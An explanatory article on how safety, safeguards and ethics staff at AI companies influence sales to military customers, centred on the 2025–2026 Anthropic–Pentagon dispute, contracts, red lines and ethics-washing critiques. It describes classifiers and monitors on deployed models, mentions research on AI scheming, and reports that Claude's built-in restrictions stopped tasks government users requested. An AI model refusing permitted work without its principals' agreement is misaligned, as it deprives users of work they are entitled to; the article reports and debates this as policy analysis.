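# Safety and ethics teams in AI companies that sell to defence and intelligence customers

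## Who decides how a military customer may use an AI model

Several companies that build advanced AI models sell them to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and also employ people to keep the models from doing harm. Most of the public evidence about these sales is American. The main sellers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok. Their largest military customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

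AI companies have only recently begun selling to defence and intelligence customers. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, the year in which US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, a general-purpose model can summarise intercepted messages, plan fuel deliveries or help pick targets, so the sale alone does little to determine how the model will be used. Someone still has to decide which uses are acceptable, whether that is the company's specialist staff, its executives, the contractors in between or the customer.

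### The people who check and the people who sell

Several groups in an AI company share the work that outsiders often attribute to a single "safety team", and they become involved in a military sale at different stages.

Safety researchers study the model itself for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a weapon, and dangerous habits, such as deceiving the user. They also advise on whether the company should release it. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science Team publish this kind of research, which Anthropic lists separately from its Safeguards team's policy testing.

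Safeguards engineers build limits around the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that screen conversations for forbidden content as they happen. When a classifier flags a conversation, the flag can change how Claude answers, stop the answer or lead staff to close the account. Usage-policy staff write the rules on permitted and forbidden uses that the classifiers help to enforce. At Anthropic they are also part of the Safeguards team, and they work with investigators in the Threat Intelligence group, who trace misuse and ban the accounts behind it. Nearly all of this enforcement depends on the company being able to see what its users are doing.

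Ethics reviewers judge whether selling a particular product to a particular customer fits the company's published principles. A company may assign this review to a committee or a few employees, or may not do it at all. Anthropic does not list choosing customers among its Safeguards team's tasks.

Government-sales staff, whose job is to win and keep contracts, are also involved. Anthropic's Head of Public Sector was the company's spokesman for its 2025 Pentagon agreement, and Google and OpenAI hold their agreements through separate legal entities, Google Public Sector LLC and OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A researcher who wants to stop a sale has to argue with colleagues who have a customer waiting.

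### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with all four companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's had already been public for a month (Breaking Defense, 2025). CDAO (2025) said the agreements were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks without a person directing every step, but it did not say for which missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) points to areas where the Department had said it wanted AI, including intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

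The $200 million was a ceiling. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently xAI's contracting entity, and the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. All were "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, which are exempt from many of the usual federal purchasing rules. The prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet had sued to obtain.

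In those pages, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets for defence uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google would also report on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI".

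Two further terms relied on the expertise of safety and policy staff. Engineers and policy experts from each company were to join officials in tabletop exercises, simulations of real situations played out in a meeting room. The companies were also to supply "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers their own next models might bring, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies which report on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. They do, but the Pentagon should still ask them, because they see their next models before anyone else can test them.

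These terms give the staff concerned a chance to be heard, and a usage-policy writer who has been briefed on real missions can write better rules. But the staff's role is only advisory. The Intercept reports no term that lets them refuse a particular use, though the government blacked out much of the text.

### One sale, step by step

The Pentagon's adoption of Claude is the best documented case, because Anthropic sued the government after a dispute over contract limits in February 2026. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August order from the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

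A company decides to bid for secret work long before it has a contract to negotiate. It needs a security clearance for its facilities, and a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting one at Top Secret level. It also needs approval to run its model on government clouds, which Claude received in June 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work. An ethics reviewer would have the most to say at the start, when the company is still choosing its strategy, but executives would make the decision. Safety staff can object on the narrower ground that the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for initially staying out of classified work.

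A military customer can bargain over the usage policy when it negotiates a contract. Anthropic has long made exceptions for government users. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early version, which kept the general bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed throughout. That month Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the government use a model for anything the law allows.

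Usage-policy staff and company lawyers can object to such a clause, but in Anthropic's case the chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated it, trading drafts with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Anthropic's head of policy joined Amodei for the decisive meeting with Hegseth. Amodei argued from what the models could do reliably and where they failed, which is the kind of evidence safety researchers supply. The researchers' findings therefore informed the negotiation, but an executive decided how to use them.

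The Pentagon has since written its own standard contract language on other aspects of model behaviour. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October memo with templates for putting the Trump administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles into AI contracts. Vendors must document that they comply.

Many military customers want an adapted model, sometimes for benign reasons. Even a public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Anthropic makes separate versions called Claude Gov for national security customers, and under the July 2025 agreement it planned prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning trained further on the Pentagon's own material.

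Safety researchers and safeguards engineers have the most influence at this step, because the company cannot adapt or test the model without them. A document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) shows why the step matters. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The phrase is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, but only weak evidence that OpenAI delivered them.

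Installing a model usually involves other companies. Claude Gov runs on infrastructure from Amazon Web Services and reached the Pentagon through partners such as Palantir, a contractor that builds data platforms for the military. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests and only answers questions and requests. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that an official, asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before the 2025 awards, cited "risk management practices" and would not elaborate.

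A safety researcher who dislikes what a contractor is building around the model has no contract with that contractor's customer and may never learn what the contractor built. Buying through a contractor can also leave the Pentagon knowing less about the model. According to the October memo, sellers closer to the original developer can generally tell it more.

Once the model is in use on a classified network, hardly anyone at the company is in a position to object. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. An employee who worries about an operation probably heard about it from a contractor or a newspaper.

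Safety researchers and policy staff get another chance to object to how a military customer uses a model when its contract is renewed or amended. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, so a customer that wants the latest abilities must return to the company. The Intercept found that later versions of the 2025 contracts added new deliverables, and HigherGov, a contracts database, shows that OpenAI's agreement was extended by a year to June 2027.

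But a military customer can also switch suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed AI contracts for its classified systems with a group of companies that included Nvidia and SpaceX, which had by then merged with xAI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, Michael said, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model from any company. With several suppliers, the Pentagon is much less affected when one of them refuses a use.

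### Four means of control

An AI company has four tools for limiting what a military customer does with its model: its usage policy, the contract, technical safeguards and its own staff on site.

The usage policy is the easiest control to write but the weakest on its own, because it binds a customer only to the extent that a contract includes it and helps only if somebody notices a breach. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical way to enforce.

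A contract clause is legally binding, but it works only if its wording covers the disputed use, the company can find out about a violation, and the company is prepared to use a remedy. OpenAI says that it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen. Termination is a blunt remedy because it ends the company's business under the agreement. If the company cannot switch off a deployed model, termination also depends on the customer to stop using it.

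There are two kinds of technical safeguard. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they stay in place on any network as long as they survive its adaptation for military use. Classifiers and monitoring have to keep running after delivery, and someone has to be able to act on the alerts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. OpenAI says its arrangement is stronger because it supplies the model only through the cloud and runs and updates the classifiers itself.

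Trained refusals also alarm the customer. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided in September, a divided D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different statute from the one in the California case, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The California judge had stressed that Anthropic could not change a deployed model. These findings are consistent, because a company may be unable to change its model after delivery and still have decided beforehand what it will refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full appeals court to rehear the case.

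The last tool is company staff who work alongside the customer. They need security clearances, the customer's permission to be there, and someone at headquarters with whom they may lawfully discuss what they see. OpenAI promises cleared engineers on site, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A February 2026 contract document obtained by The Intercept describes the engineers' job as helping government employees set up and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings". Engineers in that role can still report problems, but they should not be regarded as inspectors.

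### Where the positions part

Disagreement about these arrangements turns on three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether anyone on a company's safety or ethics teams can stop a sale, or can only advise executives who are also responsible for revenue. A team with a formal say in whether a model is released may have no say in who buys it.

A company whose leaders fully back its safety staff must still enforce its limits on a customer's network that it cannot see. People also disagree about whether it should try. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would ever hold "any veto power" over the department. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's AI plans, also objects to private corporations making decisions in warfare that states should make.

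When a company publicly announces a red line, a use it will not permit for any customer, its employees and critics can hold it to that promise. Keeping the promise may lose the company a customer as large as the Pentagon. Breaking it may lose the company staff or other business, or hurt its reputation. It may also do the company little harm, in which case the staff who argue for keeping the promise have little bargaining power.

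## The case for limits set and defended by the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to sell AI to the armed forces, and both name uses they will not support. Both think a careful company should take the work, publicly set a few limits and defend them when the customer objects.

Four arguments support having the company set and defend the limits. Developers know how their own models fail. Only a company that sells to the military can influence how the military uses AI. A public promise attracts staff, customers and investors, and the company could lose them by breaking it. A published limit gives outsiders a standard by which to judge the company. These arguments rest on different facts and sometimes support different decisions.

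### Why the companies sell

Both companies' stated reasons begin with the rivalry between democracies and authoritarian states. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The underlying concern predates the contracts, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, and were not confident that this would go well.

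Amodei also thinks that democracies can misuse AI. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that they should use it for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he drew an absolute line at mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda against them.

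OpenAI (2024) set out its approach on the day the White House released a national security memorandum on AI. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* quotes its central claim, that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development". In its principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, OpenAI also argues that officials cannot regulate AI, or defend against it, unless they have access to it and understand it. OpenAI says its duty is to all of humanity, so its interests are broader than any one government's. But it fears that the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not. It does not treat every ally as a suitable customer, and says it may end a partnership with a government that persistently departs from its principles.

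There are commercial reasons too, which neither company stresses. Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* that the enormous cost of developing AI had made defence contracts attractive because they can bring in money for years.

### What developers know

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, includes the emails in which Amodei argued from Anthropic's knowledge of its models. On 15 January 2026 he told Under Secretary Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Edge cases are unusual situations that training and testing may have missed, and failure modes are the ways a model tends to go wrong. In the same email Amodei deferred to the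 Pentagon's expertise in running military operations and claimed only that Anthropic knew more about Claude.

A developer's knowledge of its model can justify a limit only if that knowledge matters for the use in question and the customer could not easily get it from its own tests. The developer also has to report what it knows honestly, even when doing so would lose it a sale. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model, but it sees only the finished product, whereas Anthropic chose the training data and methods.

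Anthropic's two limits depend on this knowledge to different degrees. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, mostly because he considers today's models too unreliable. He called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection would weaken if later models passed the right tests, although he also wants oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

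The objection to mass surveillance is also partly technical. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But Amodei's concern is mostly about the law. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A more reliable model would make this problem worse. A developer may be the first to notice that its models can do this, but deciding that a government should not do it is a political judgement, in which safety researchers have no special expertise.

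When Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no vendor would hold a veto, he also called its concerns "understandable", according to an account the government did not dispute.

OpenAI also applies the argument to the people who use the model. It warns in its principles that human reviewers may defer to a system's outputs or have too little time to check them. A person may then approve every decision without exercising real judgement. A developer that understands this risk can design tools that make it practical for people to review the system's work, step in or switch the system off.

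### Influence from the inside

Microsoft made an early version of the argument from presence while bidding for JEDI, a contract to rebuild the Pentagon's computing infrastructure. The industry was debating whether technology companies should supply the military at all. Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) argued that nobody could expect wise decisions about autonomous weapons if the people who knew the most about technology "withdraw from the conversation". The company wanted a voice in public debate, but did not name any military use it would refuse. Employees who objected to military work could ask to move to other projects.

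OpenAI claims more direct influence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in February 2026 that the company would control its technical safeguards and decide which models to deploy and where, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). It would keep its models in the cloud and off "edge systems", which can include aircraft and drones. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It expected to join a working group in which AI companies, cloud providers and officials would discuss new capabilities and privacy.

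The argument is more pressing when a rival is ready to sell to the military. If a careful company turns the work down, the military will buy the rival's model instead, and the rival may ask for no limits. The careful company then loses a customer without preventing any of the uses it feared. Refusing does less harm if the rival has similar standards, or if its model is so much worse that the military does less with it.

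Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns. If he was right, Anthropic's departure would leave the work to less demanding sellers, as the argument implies. But a seller has the most influence while it is hard to replace. Anthropic was briefly hard to replace because it was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks.

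Selling to the military can also change the company. A former Pentagon official told Hays that some companies try to stay out of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack on an enemy, but that their concerns sometimes fade as the money grows. "Once you get in, you want to expand," the official said. The argument from presence therefore also has to assume that the company's standards will survive the relationship.

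### A promise that is costly to break

A company that publicly announces a red line puts its reputation at risk, which makes the announcement a commitment device, a promise that changes later choices because breaking it brings a penalty. The red line attracts employees who care about safety, customers who want a trustworthy supplier, and some investors, all of whom can leave if the company abandons it. When a military customer later asks the company to drop the limit, executives have to weigh those losses against the value of the contract. Safety staff then have a business argument for keeping the limit as well as a moral one.

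Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has since resigned from Anthropic, joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. Such a reputation can also make outsiders more willing to believe a company on other subjects, as Scott Alexander argued in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic had recently published work that played down the danger of AI models scheming for power, and Alexander thought this might be either its honest opinion or an excuse to drop inconvenient safety research. He took the company's stand against the Pentagon as evidence of honesty, because a company that cared only about profit would have given in.

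The threat of losing staff and customers deters a company from dropping a limit it has promised to keep only if the company thinks the loss is likely enough. Suppose a company could gain $200 million by dropping the limit but would lose $1 billion if staff and customers left in protest. If it considered only money, it would keep the limit only if it thought the chance of that loss was above one in five.

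That chance depends on whether the promise is specific, whether people can see a breach, and whether someone is willing to punish it. If any of these conditions is missing altogether, the promise has no force.

A promise to use AI responsibly is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been broken. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is better, though people can still disagree about what "fully" means. OpenAI's principles rule out the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". Under them, people must make informed decisions about how the military deploys the system, such as what type of target it may engage, where and for how long, but they need not approve every action. This rule may well be sensible, and it is far more informative than a slogan, but it depends heavily on what "appropriate" means, and OpenAI applies the rule itself.

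A breach by the company is easier to detect than one by the military. If a company deletes a limit from its public policy, or signs a contract that gives the limit up, employees and reporters have a fair chance of finding out. If the military crosses the line on a classified network, the company may never know. Alexander points out that even if it did know, secrecy rules would probably stop it from mentioning the breach, let alone challenging it. Reputation therefore does more to stop a company from signing away its limits than to stop a customer from breaking them. Alexander thinks secrecy could occasionally help the company too. If the Pentagon ordered a forbidden use and the company refused, it would be hard for the Pentagon to sue over a classified action.

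Staff, customers and investors also differ in how ready they are to punish a company. Hays reports that Silicon Valley firms once avoided military work to recruit and keep left-leaning engineers, and that layoffs after the pandemic discouraged employees from protesting. Some people will punish a company for keeping its commitments. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company will keep a red line only if it has more to fear from the line's supporters than from its opponents.

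### A standard that others can use

A published limit is useful even to people who are not customers and so cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) gives transparency as the reason for publishing the principles. Once the text is public, an employee who questions a deal can cite the company's rule instead of a personal objection. A journalist who obtains a contract can compare it with the promise. A court can enforce the limit if the contract includes it, and legislators can copy it into law.

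OpenAI involved its employees in writing the rules. It held listening sessions and consulted staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships, and David Kris, a national security expert, helped run the process. It plans to apply the principles as a common-law court would, building up "case law" in which each decision on a proposed deal guides later ones. This would make it harder for executives to treat every large sale as an exception. But OpenAI promises only to share the precedents internally, as far as its legal and security obligations allow, so outsiders could not check whether a new decision fits the earlier ones.

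A company that sells shares to the public has more reason to be careful about what it says. The State of AI points out that a prospectus is a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy the stock, and that the company can be liable for it. Anthropic had discussed the dangers of AI for years without risking this kind of liability.

Both companies treat their limits partly as a stand-in for laws that do not exist yet. Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, and says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". On this view, elected officials can replace a company's red line with a rule of their own.

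OpenAI also says that it does not and should not oversee the government. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for public oversight bodies. The company also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a government decision made with AI. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings. They have legal authority over the agency using the model, which a company's safety team lacks, but they still need access to the records and the will to examine them. OpenAI says in its principles that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use.

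### Where the arguments conflict

A company has to choose between these arguments when a customer will buy only if it drops or weakens a limit. If it cares most about presence, it has reason to accept imperfect terms, because it can keep pressing for better ones while working with the customer. A company that cares most about its reputation has reason to refuse, because a concession suggests to staff and customers that its other red lines are negotiable too.

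In February 2026, Sam Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. But he still wanted a deal that would let the military use ChatGPT in sensitive settings, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI reached a deal on 27 February, hours after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms.

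OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" because it trusted its own safeguards to protect the red lines. It also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reported a mounting backlash to the decision. In answers reproduced in Briefly's *5 big takeaways from Sam Altman's Saturday night AMA*, Altman acknowledged that if the attempt to calm the dispute failed, OpenAI would "continue to be characterized as rushed and uncareful".

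Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially purchased data. Amodei had described the use of purchased data as a gap in the law. Someone who believes companies gain influence by working with the Pentagon can argue that only a company with a contract could have won the change, while someone who believes companies respond to threats to their reputation can credit the backlash. The timing fits both explanations.

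Anthropic thought it would have to give up too much to stay. It told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The news site The Information published what it described as a memo from Amodei to his employees, in which he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The two companies disagree on a factual question, whether a company can stop a forbidden use after it has signed a contract. OpenAI gave up little to gain a place inside if its safeguards work as it says, but if they don't, it gave up its chance to refuse in return for influence it cannot exercise.

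A company that would never walk away from a customer has little to bargain with, so the influence it gains by staying depends to some extent on its willingness to leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which showed that Anthropic was prepared to lose the work and would not disrupt military operations to get its way. But besides changing suppliers, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would challenge the designation in court, which a smaller company might not have been able to afford.

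A company's knowledge of its models can also conflict with its need to protect its reputation. If tests showed that a future model was reliable enough for a weapon its developer had ruled out, the developer would have reason, by its own logic, to relax the limit. Outsiders who could not see the tests would have trouble telling whether the company had learned something or had given in to a customer, and might punish it either way. A company can reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would change its mind.

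Working with the military can also reduce accountability. Secrecy law prevents the employees who see most of what a military customer does with a model from telling the public or most of their colleagues. Employees of a company that doesn't do this work can speak freely, but they know much less about what the military is doing.

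## Two cases against relying on company limits

Officials in the Trump administration and many researchers and campaigners do not want to rely on limits that AI companies set for themselves, but they have different reasons and would replace those limits with very different things. The officials think the companies want too much say over the armed forces. The researchers and campaigners think the companies' safety staff have too little influence and mostly make defence and intelligence sales look respectable.

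### The argument from democratic authority

Pete Hegseth turned the government's view into purchasing policy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. It committed the Department of War to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force that uses models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

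Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as people intend. On this view, a supplier's usage policy looks like another cause of delay to remove, along with slow certification and restrictions on sharing data.

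Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that it is undemocratic for a company to limit how the military uses its AI. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he explained that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the Pentagon complies. A company that adds its own restrictions is making policy without having been elected. Michael still supported restraints on the military, citing the country's surveillance laws and the Pentagon's own regulations on autonomy, and said he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". His example was a swarm of drones approaching a base faster than people can react. If a person had to approve every shot, soldiers could be killed, and their commanders would have to answer for the deaths.

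Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, thinks the problem affects even limits that nobody would oppose. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, sets out Luckey's argument before disputing it. A contract might forbid the military to target innocent civilians, but someone then has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and the supplier gains a say in both. Careful drafting can reduce the difficulty, but wars produce cases the drafters did not foresee. Voters can remove a government that decides such cases badly, but they cannot remove a chief executive.

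The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, was more concerned about dependence. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's case before the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that control of operations cannot rest with "a private permission structure". After Anthropic won in California, Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that it should not expect to become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

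This argument holds even if the supplier is not malicious. If a company can withhold a technology, alter it or attach conditions to it, a commander who depends on it has to plan for the possibility that it will not do what is needed. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry about Claude's refusals when it ruled for the Pentagon in September.

Anthropic's own warnings about AI have helped its opponents. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that the company helped persuade people that advanced AI is powerful enough to need controls on its spread. Officials could then say that something so powerful should not be left to a private company. According to Wiblin, the technology analyst Ben Thompson went further, arguing that no government would tolerate a company that might become as powerful as its army, so Anthropic could either submit or expect the government to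 try to destroy it.

Wiblin replies that Thompson may have predicted how powerful governments behave, but has not shown that they are right to do so. Fear of private power also doesn't explain the government's conduct well. A government with that fear would presumably want rules for the whole industry, and would not be much reassured by a rival company offering easier terms.

### What a supplier may decline

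Declining to supply a service is different from commanding an army. Amodei acknowledged in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Wiblin thinks Luckey conflates two ideas. Democracy requires that elected leaders decide questions of national security, but it does not require private citizens to supply their labour and products for any purpose the government chooses, on terms the government alone sets.

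Wiblin suggests that a secretary of defence might even welcome some restrictions, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll makes it harder to claim that such restrictions defy the public, though it gives companies no authority over the armed forces.

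"Veto" also overstates a supplier's power, since the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. Its May 2026 agreements for classified networks covered seven other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection, according to DW. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) adds that the Pentagon already runs dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. A supplier cannot take back a model that the customer has downloaded. Anthropic's refusal could therefore make a forbidden use slower, more expensive or less effective, but would seldom prevent it. This answers Hegseth, but it also means that company limits are weak protection for the people the models are used against.

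AFPI's narrower point about dependence is partly right. The Pentagon needed months to move most of its classified work off Claude, and nobody can change suppliers halfway through an operation. But the Pentagon knew about the limits before it became dependent. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 contract. The administration changed its terms afterwards. The contract also did not allow Anthropic to cut the military off suddenly, and Wiblin says the government accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

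Wiblin concedes that the government could reasonably end a contract and hire someone else because of a supplier's moral qualms, and Thayer concedes that a company may decline the work. They are therefore closer on whether each side may refuse to deal with the other than the talk of vetoes and corporate rule suggests. They disagree much more about what the government may do to a company besides taking its business elsewhere.

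In a CBS interview, Amodei had to explain why a private company should have more say than the Pentagon. He answered that Anthropic's exceptions covered about 1% of uses and that, as far as the company knew, nobody in the field had run into them (Versolexis' *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*). If so, the military would give up little by accepting them. An official could reply that such a limit may first restrict the military in an emergency, when it would be most dangerous. The same is true of any rule against rare and serious acts, including those Congress writes.

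Much therefore depends on whether Michael was right that existing law is enough. His case is weak on surveillance. Amodei told him that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and the legal gap that lets agencies buy Americans' personal records without a warrant supports this. The Internet Governance Project reports that the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for contract language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. The refusal does not prove that the Pentagon was planning such collection, because Michael objected on principle to any company adding to the law.

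The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before the military deploys them. But as Rosen notes, the directive is internal policy, not backed by statute. Hegseth's memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The memorandum's unclassified text neither mentions the directive nor exempts it from the board's authority. So although Michael based his argument on Congress, some of the restraint he relied on came from rules that the Pentagon can change by itself. Officials who answer to an elected president may be entitled to change those rules, but the rules are still a weaker assurance than a law.

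### The charge of ethics washing

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021), a review of the debate, defines "ethics washing" as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. The charge can be true even if every member of a safety team is sincere. A researcher may do honest work on a model's failures while the company publicizes that work as evidence that it handles its military contracts responsibly.

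Green finds that corporate principles are usually too vague to settle a decision, and that the boards and teams responsible for them lack the authority to stop projects. Members of these boards and teams learn to propose changes that suit the business. One senior researcher at a technology company told ethnographers that colleagues would skip an ethics process if they saw it as a roadblock, "because they do not have to". Discussion also tends to focus on how to build a system well rather than whether to build it. In a military sale, staff might spend months working on the accuracy of a targeting tool without anyone asking them whether the company should be selling one.

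Green gives two examples of experts or companies excluding the hardest questions from discussion. The European Commission's expert group on AI had 52 members, including four ethicists. One of the ethicists, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting red lines for AI, but industry representatives got them removed. At the Asilomar conference in the 1970s, biologists discussed how to govern genetic engineering but left out biological warfare. They treated the remaining questions as a technical problem that only biologists could judge.

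van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, puts some of the blame on the principles themselves. A company can "shop" for the ones that restrict it least. The article also cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on how software engineers behaved. Van Maanen would start from concrete cases, and recalls a US commission on research ethics whose members usually agreed about what to do in a particular case, then fell out when they turned to moral theory. OpenAI's plan to treat decisions on government deals as "case law" comes closer to this than a list of principles does. But van Maanen also wants ethicists to study the politics around a technology, and a company's private file of precedents is an unlikely place for that.

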